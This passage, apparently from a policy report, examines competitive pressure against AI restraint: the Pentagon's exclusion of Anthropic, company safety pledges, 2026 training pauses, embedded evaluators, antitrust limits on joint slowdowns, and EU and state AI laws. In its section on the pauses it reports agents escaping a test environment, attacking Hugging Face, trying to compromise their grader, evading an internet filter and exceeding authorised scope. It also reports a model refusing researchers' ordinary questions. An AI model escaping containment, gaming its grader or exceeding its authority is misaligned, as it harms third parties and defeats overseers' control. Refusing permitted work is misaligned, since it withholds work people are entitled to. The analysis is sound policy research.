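It is also unclear how much of the pressure came from the limits themselves. If Lin is right, a company that refused quietly might have lost only the contract, but if the appeals court is right, the refusal alone was enough to justify exclusion from defence work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. That would increase the risk for any developer that limits military use, whether or not it criticises the government.

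The dispute was about how a customer may use a finished model, so it is little evidence of how the department would treat a supplier that trained more slowly or tested for longer. But a military that wants the best models soon might object to that too.

### The case for letting elected governments decide

The department's supporters argue that a company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a type of weapon, but neither voters nor soldiers choose Anthropic's managers. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, backed the department in court.

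According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the court's majority had a practical concern that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. The Pentagon told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, claimed that the company had wanted the military to call it in real time for permission to make an exception.

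Anthropic's evidence addresses part of this. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. The company cannot see how the military uses Claude, and it cannot change or switch off a model it has delivered. That leaves the restrictions trained into a model before delivery, which the appeals court considered sufficient. Testing could reveal many of them, but probably not every refusal that might occur in combat.

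The two sides may also disagree less about which uses to allow than about who decides. In February the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. In November, however, Michael said that Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The prohibitions he described are broader than the two restrictions in the court record.

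The argument from elections does not settle which limits are wise, since laws can lag behind technology. It also supports strict purchasing terms as much as loose ones, because an elected government could require a longer testing period. But purchasing terms can change with an official's preferences. The department bought Claude for about two years with the restrictions in place, then treated them as unacceptable. Developers that adopted a safety practice to win contracts could not be sure the next defence secretary would still want it.

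### How much leverage a buyer has

Direct payments give the American government little leverage over the largest developers. Anthropic's $200 million defence agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 2 per cent of the annualised revenue of more than $5 billion that the company reported in August 2025. By February 2026 that revenue had reached $14 billion, which reduced the share to about 0.7 per cent. OpenAI, Google and xAI also won defence agreements with the same ceiling. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI offered their models to federal agencies for $1 a year, which suggests that they valued future business and influence more than immediate income.

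A government has more leverage if its terms also bind its contractors. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the most it could earn in a year from the defence agreement. Anthropic had reason to give the court a high estimate, but more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

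Much of this leverage came from measures that Lin found unlawful, including the ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors. The surviving exclusion is narrower. Contractors need to remove Claude only from defence work, and only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Investors evidently did not expect the exclusion to ruin the company, although Lin had blocked the broadest measures since March.

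The buyer also depended on the supplier, and a threat to stop buying is less believable when the buyer needs the product. Trump's order gave the department six months to replace Claude, and Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In April, several agencies were seeking access to Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws.

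The department could also impose a safety requirement through the same chain of contractors, by requiring them to use only independently tested models. A developer whose models weren't tested would then risk losing sales to all of those contractors, much as a tanker without the required equipment risked losing insurance and access to ports. Developers could meet this requirement more easily than the 2026 demand if testing didn't conflict with their principles.

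### Buying together

Several governments could combine their purchases to gain leverage. Suppose each of five states offers Alder a contract worth 20 in profit, and meeting a safety condition would cost Alder 70. No state can persuade Alder alone, but any four can, since their contracts are worth 80. The fifth could stay out and benefit from safer models without restricting its choice of supplier. If two states stay out for this reason, the other three contracts are worth only 60, and Alder refuses the condition.

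Governments have pooled purchases for other reasons. European Union members bought Covid-19 vaccines together, partly to avoid bidding against each other. For AI, public buyers have mostly shared contract language. The European Commission has published model clauses for public bodies, and the GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023, shares standard terms among American local governments. These clauses and terms help small buyers ask for the same information, but they don't commit the buyers to reject a supplier together. No group of states appears to have made joint AI purchases conditional on limits to frontier development.

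Such a group would also have to deal with the United States, whose defence department currently wants fewer restrictions from suppliers. If the two buyers disagreed only about uses, a developer could satisfy both by offering them different terms, as Anthropic did with its separate policy for the military. But the developer would have to follow a cap on training for everyone or lose the group's business. For the developer to accept the cap, the group's contracts would have to be worth more than everything it expected to earn from a larger model, including from the American government.

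## Evidence from the conduct of AI companies

Frontier developers have made public safety promises since 2023, long enough for researchers to check some of them. How companies have acted on these promises is the closest thing to direct evidence of the pressure to defect, because their own revenue and competitive position are at stake.

### How well companies kept early promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models by attacking them, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

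*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores the 16 companies using only what each had published about itself by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

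A score of zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept a commitment, but the company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some of the 16 companies hardly develop models, and the July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available. A company that never built such a model could score badly without breaking its word.

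The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers. Membership may encourage companies to comply, but these companies also have large safety teams and attract the most scrutiny, which could also explain their scores. The scores don't measure how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, since a company can score well for things it already did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment.

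At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies made promises that went further. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. By late 2025, eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

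*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that did appear against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which is partly to be expected in a young field. A more serious problem is that many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

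None of the White House commitments limited how fast a company could develop AI, so even perfect compliance would be weak evidence that a company would slow down. The Seoul promise could require a company to stop, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies take their rivals' behaviour into account. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

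Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The wording agreed in Seoul has no such exception.

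These clauses would affect a race in different ways. OpenAI's clause takes effect only after a rival has released something dangerous, so if every company had the same clause, all of them could keep their safeguards until one of them made such a release. A rule that requires a lead before a company pauses can prevent restraint from starting. Suppose two companies would each pause only with a lead of at least six months. If one is three months ahead, neither pauses, even if both would gladly pause together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, by contrast, companies slow down together once they are level.

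The clauses show that both companies wanted to avoid S, the payoff for holding back alone, or at least to be allowed to avoid it. A company that already planned to loosen its safeguards could also use a rival's conduct as an excuse.

Anthropic had revised an awkward promise before. In 2023 it committed to define the safety level it calls ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it had set capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning signs it had promised. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Researchers who checked only the policy in force would have missed the change.

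It can also be hard to tell when a company has reached one of its own thresholds. In November 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy, based on her own reading of the policy and a METR report (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood.

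### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the agents tried to compromise the system grading them. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, this was the first verifiable case of a major developer losing control of its model during a structured evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions.

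OpenAI gave dates for its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India covered OpenAI's September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

| Company and date | What came before | What it halted | For how long | Rivals' releases around that time |
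|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | Signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities | Internal work on Astra that lacked stronger controls | Open-ended | Meta's Muse Glimmer (10 August), xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August) |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning meant for deployment | Two weeks | Muse Glimmer, Grok 4.6 |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | DeepSeek's experimental V4 Flash (21 August) |
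| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Its models' breaches of three outside organisations during tests | External cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Muse Glimmer, Grok 4.6, V4 Flash |
| OpenAI, by 25 September | An agent's escape from an internet filter on 20 September | All other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Google's Gemini 4 Argon (30 September, limited access) |
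| OpenAI, reported 28 September | Internal tests in which GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | That model's public release, planned for October | Open-ended | Gemini 4 Argon |

Reuters reported the last of these decisions in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Accounts of the September training pause differ. OpenAI's report focused on the agent that evaded the filter, while the Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites.

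The August pauses did not keep either company's next product off the market for long. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a larger sacrifice, because OpenAI gave up a planned release while Anthropic and Google were launching new models.

Anthropic later delayed its next flagship's main training run by at least six weeks, which was also modest relative to the company's pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). At twice the old speed, a company that stopped all capability research for six weeks of the year would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in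 92. At 1.3 times the old speed, it would make almost 60 weeks' worth. Delaying one training run while other research continues would slow a company less than stopping all capability research for the same period.

METR's work began before Amodei called for a slowdown in September and covers too little time afterwards to show whether he changed his company's conduct.

### Caution, coordination or fear of the consequences

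The dates are little evidence that the two companies coordinated their pauses. Each company paused after its own incidents, announced its pauses separately, and kept releasing models while the other was holding something back. Neither made its pauses conditional on the other's.

Unilateral caution fits better, especially for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back after its own tests. But an agent that exceeds its authority can also damage a customer's systems and lead to a lawsuit, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to delay the model even if its managers did not consider wider dangers.

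Legal and political pressure increased during the same months. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, opened an investigation into several AI companies. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit came after the pauses, so it cannot have caused them, but OpenAI's lawyers could have expected such a case once the Hugging Face attack was public.

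These motives are hard to separate because they led to the same action, but the difference matters for predicting what companies will do next. If they stop mainly because an incident has exposed them to lawsuits and bad publicity, they will do little about dangers that haven't yet caused an incident or that would mostly harm other people. Liability would still be useful because it makes careless developers bear more of the harm they cause, which lowers T without any agreement among rivals.

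A better test would compare how companies respond to incidents that become public with how they respond to similar ones that stay private. If companies paused for equally long in both cases, that would suggest caution. The public record doesn't allow this comparison because it contains few private incidents and no reliable count of them.

### From the July letter to the September essay

In July 2026, before any of these pauses, high-ranking employees of several leading AI developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the American government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The signatories know this pressure firsthand, but they signed as employees and could not commit their companies.

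On 12 September, Dario Amodei published a plan for pacing AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of development. AI systems had begun to help build their successors (recursive self-improvement), and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time, but he believed an extra year or two would now be very valuable.

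His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of its own employees.
- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others. Starting with evaluators makes sense in a trust dilemma, because they could later confirm that every company was keeping to a common limit. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that nobody can measure the rate of self-improvement from outside, since a data centre training an AI's successor looks the same as one answering questions about recipes. Embedded evaluators would see more, but they would still need an agreed measure of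 speed.

Amodei also argues that good practices can spread through competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies usually become more interested in a practice once a few recruits have mentioned it. If he is right, a company that skimps on safety loses staff, which adds to the pressure to coordinate. His evidence is his own recollection, and he has an interest in believing that Anthropic improves its rivals.

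### Matching a pledge and carrying it out

OpenAI's response is a small test of this theory. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed pacing and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what was removed.

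Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, began by reviewing a single chapter of one of the company's risk reports and needs permission to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open.

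OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The AI safety group Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

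These agreements are narrower than the September pledge. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo's team may speak to and can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements, which nobody was forcing OpenAI to make, but concludes that they do not amount to employee-level access.

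Competition led OpenAI to match Anthropic's promise within hours, but two months later OpenAI had delivered only part of what it had promised. The agreements cover a first phase, and OpenAI has said that longer engagements will follow.

Even when outside evaluators have deep access, the public depends on the company to release the evidence. METR did its November assessment of Anthropic under an earlier arrangement, separate from the embedded team. It could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. Arms inspectors face a similar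 trade-off between transparency and security.

### The White House accord

On 29 September executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. It has four layers: internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties, no agency to supervise it and no technical standards for the auditors to apply.

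The accord commits all six companies to the same steps, so none has to be the only one bearing the cost of audits. It does not limit the speed of development. OpenAI later cited the accord when it announced its four agreements, so this political promise, shared with rivals, may have added to the pressure from Altman's own pledge.

By December 2026 the companies had carried out little beyond the evaluators:

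| Promise or proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Employee-like access for evaluators | METR working inside Anthropic, narrower assessments agreed at OpenAI |
| Internal team and external auditor under the accord | Due by 31 December |
| Minimum internal standards under the accord | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| Review of compliance by an independent board committee | A target date of 31 January 2027 |
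| Common limits on the rate of progress | Still a proposal |

The deadlines come from a White House statement that Reuters reported. In his November essay, Amodei proposed speed limits as one of five principles for future legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing.

### Why a joint slowdown could be illegal

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal problem that states do not. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

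Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output. If the agreement had no purpose except to restrict production, it would be illegal per se, and a safety justification would be unlikely to change that. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Court refused to accept a defence that assumed competition itself was unreasonable.

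Four subscribers to AI services made a similar argument when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also called xAI) and Google on 18 September 2026. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They say the coordination began with the July statement and mostly took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is a proposed class action, so the four want to represent other subscribers too. No court had certified the class by 3 October, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

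The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and there is little public evidence of one. The executives supported a general idea, or "variations" of it in Miller's (2026) words, but announced no speed, schedule or way to check compliance. Anthropic, xAI's rivals and others went on releasing models, which suggests that the companies either had no secret agreement to slow down or were not keeping it.

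Even an antitrust lawsuit that would probably fail may discourage companies from agreeing to pace together. Suppose that pacing together is worth 6 to Alder and racing is worth 4. If Alder sees a 20 per cent chance that a court will order it to pay damages of 15, the expected value of pacing falls to 3, and Alder will race. Successful private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses under American antitrust law, so companies with millions of subscribers have to take the risk seriously.

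### Ways around the antitrust problem

Amodei had anticipated the difficulty. He asked the government to mediate talks between companies or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start providing assurance about safety. Both can be right, because a company can admit evaluators or delay its own model without consulting anyone, while a shared limit on training may need legal protection.

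Existing antitrust law protects only some of what the companies might do together. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, and participants that notify the government are generally liable only for actual rather than triple damages. Joint alignment research could qualify much more easily than an agreement to train fewer models. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes companies that agree to slow down from companies that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable. The second approach is legally safer, but each company could still race.

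Developers could also ask the Justice Department whether it would oppose a planned agreement. A favourable answer would not bind private plaintiffs, so subscribers could still sue. Congress could provide more certainty with a safe harbour for talks about specified dangers, but not for talks about prices or customers. It could also impose a common limit by law, which would remove the need for a private agreement. Companies may generally lobby together for such a law without violating antitrust rules.

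The Trump administration has shown little interest in a slowdown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against companies using safety concerns to win rules that protect them from competition.

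### Critics who see a cartel

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would benefit Anthropic and other established companies, because new ones could not afford the regulatory burden. It also questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that METR receives part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It acknowledges that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine adds that Anthropic is paying Accenture, another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) holds that evaluators should not depend on the company financially, which would be difficult with a contract of that size.

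Other critics accept that AI needs restraint but do not trust the companies to provide it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

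A leading company stands to gain from a common speed limit, which could make its position easier to hold, but that self-interest does not make the limit useless. American banks wanted the Basel Accord partly to burden their Japanese competitors, and DuPont expected to profit from substitutes for CFCs. An agreement's terms are better evidence of its purpose than its proposer's motives. A cartel would want to discuss prices, exempt its members' existing models and keep outsiders away from its records, whereas a safety agreement would apply the strictest limits to the most capable models and let evaluators publish their findings.

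By that test, the evidence is mixed. Anthropic gave METR the right to publish findings that Anthropic cannot veto, which a cartel would be unlikely to do. But it also supports stricter chip controls on China and chooses its own evaluators. No binding limit exists, so it is unknown how Anthropic would behave if one made it lose the lead.

### What two companies and six months can establish

All six decisions in the table of pauses came from two companies within two months. Several followed the same attack, and the same managers made most of them, so they amount to closer to two or three independent observations than six. They disprove the claim that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a company would pause for a year, which would give rivals time to take its customers.

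The record also over-represents pauses that companies wanted to publicise, since a developer might delay a model for safety reasons and keep quiet to avoid alarming customers.

The evaluator pledges offer a cleaner comparison, since Anthropic and OpenAI made similar promises on the same day and Anthropic gave evaluators much wider access. But Anthropic had already worked with METR for a year on reviews of its risk reports, while OpenAI was responding to a more serious incident and had more to fear from what an outsider might publish. With only two companies, no one can tell how much of the gap comes from these circumstances and how much from a weaker commitment at OpenAI.

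Embedded evaluators could improve this evidence by recording every significant delay, its reason and its length, including delays the company never announces. If several companies allowed this, a researcher could see whether companies shorten their safety work in the weeks after a rival releases a stronger model. This would measure defection pressure much more directly than anything companies now publish, and they would not have to agree on a common speed first.

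## Evidence from AI laws and talks between governments

Competing companies may not be able to lawfully agree to limit how fast they develop AI, but a government can impose the same duty on all of them. Each developer then has less reason to fear being the only one that complies. But the government may worry about countries with looser rules, so a law can shift the pressure to defect from companies to states.

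### The EU rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These rules don't limit how capable a model may be, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs a tenth the size of the EU's threshold.

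A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The first signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rules on copyright. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

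The Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code, so Meta's refusal was not free-riding in the full sense. Meta must show its compliance in some other way. A signature is also weak evidence of restraint, because signatories gained a predictable way to meet duties they would have had anyway.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release.

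In early November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying both companies had filed incident reports. But the Commission still did not know how many incidents had occurred or which had happened in Europe, and it had learned of some from the press. She said the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

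Virkkunen said the Commission could open investigations, but by early December there was no public sign that it had fined a model developer or restricted a model. Four months of enforcement show that the law can make companies answer questions, but not yet that it changes what they build.

### When a company complies, delays or leaves

Breaking a rule can be profitable even after a company pays the fine. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If the developer expected to earn an extra €1 billion by skipping a required test, it would expect to gain €400 million even if it were certain to pay the maximum. Losing access to the market could cost it much more than the fine.

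Suppose, with invented figures, that Alder earns a profit of 20 a year from European customers and that the European duties cost it 6 a year, so it complies. If it needs three extra months to prepare, it can release its model elsewhere first and give up about 5 in European profit. It will leave Europe only if the duties cost more than 20 a year, and even then it must consider that Birch may take over its customers and use the revenue to compete with it in other markets.

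Past disputes mostly fit this pattern, although they involved other laws. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The company restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. In 2024 Apple said it would delay its new AI features in the EU because of competition rules, and it began offering them on European iPhones the following spring. Large companies tend to delay or change a product because leaving for good would let a rival take the market.

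The calculation would change if the EU tried to slow development itself. A cap on training, like government purchasing terms, would affect all of Alder's business, so Alder might prefer to give up the 20. The Act also applies mainly to models that a developer puts on the European market, so a company that kept its most capable model for its own research could avoid many of the duties.

### Do developers accept duties that also bind rivals?

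If developers cut corners only because they fear losing to each other, they should welcome a law that binds them all. American states have tested this several times, including in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and be able to shut down their models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although it would have bound all three. Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk supported it. The governor vetoed the bill.

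New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was better received. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law when the governor signed it in December 2025, while asking for a federal one. However, the governor's amendments removed the original bill's ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also a major donor to a political group that campaigned against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores.

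These cases suggest that developers accept shared duties more readily when the duties are light. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published safety frameworks, so a law requiring one changed little for them, much like the shallow treaties that Downs and colleagues describe. But SB 1047 also drew objections that were not about burden. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate dangers to national security, and a company could sincerely hold that view and still accept the same duties in a federal law.

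Illinois has gone further than New York by requiring outside audits, so a developer is no longer the only judge of whether it followed its own safety plan. Six companies promised something similar in the White House accord, and a state law can attach consequences to breaking that promise. But an audit slows a developer down only if somebody can act on the findings. Both state laws will face a harder test when a developer has to delay a profitable release to comply while its rivals' models are already on sale.

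### The EU postpones some duties

The EU also regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Most of the rules for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in products such as medical devices and toys by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Competitiveness was part of the case for delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause and warned that complicated rules were putting Europe's position in the global AI race at risk. According to Legal 500, the recitals of the law that delayed the rules give different reasons. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

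Both explanations are probably partly true. Companies would have struggled to comply without standards, but legislators could have made the duties apply as soon as the standards were ready, as the Commission first proposed. They chose fixed dates instead, which give companies more certainty and also the full delay even if the standards arrive early.

The postponement is poor evidence that the frontier race has overwhelmed European regulators, because they did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. The same law also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that these bans took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. Few governments would fear losing an AI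 race by banning such systems.

### Washington tries to override the states

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

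The administration argued in the order that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win a race against foreign adversaries. It added that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for start-ups, and that some states were regulating business outside their borders. It also objected to laws against algorithmic discrimination, which it said could force models to give false answers. Opponents replied that Congress had passed nothing to replace the state laws. Some Republican senators particularly wanted to keep the states' protections for children and musicians.

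How strongly foreign competition counts against an AI law depends on what the law requires. New York's RAISE Act applies to any large developer that offers its models in the state, so a developer cannot avoid the law by moving its offices to Texas. A Chinese developer with no customers in New York can still ignore it, so in that sense the burden falls mainly on American companies such as OpenAI. But publishing a safety plan costs a leading developer very little compared with training a model. Competitiveness would be a much better argument against a state cap on training than against the laws states have passed.

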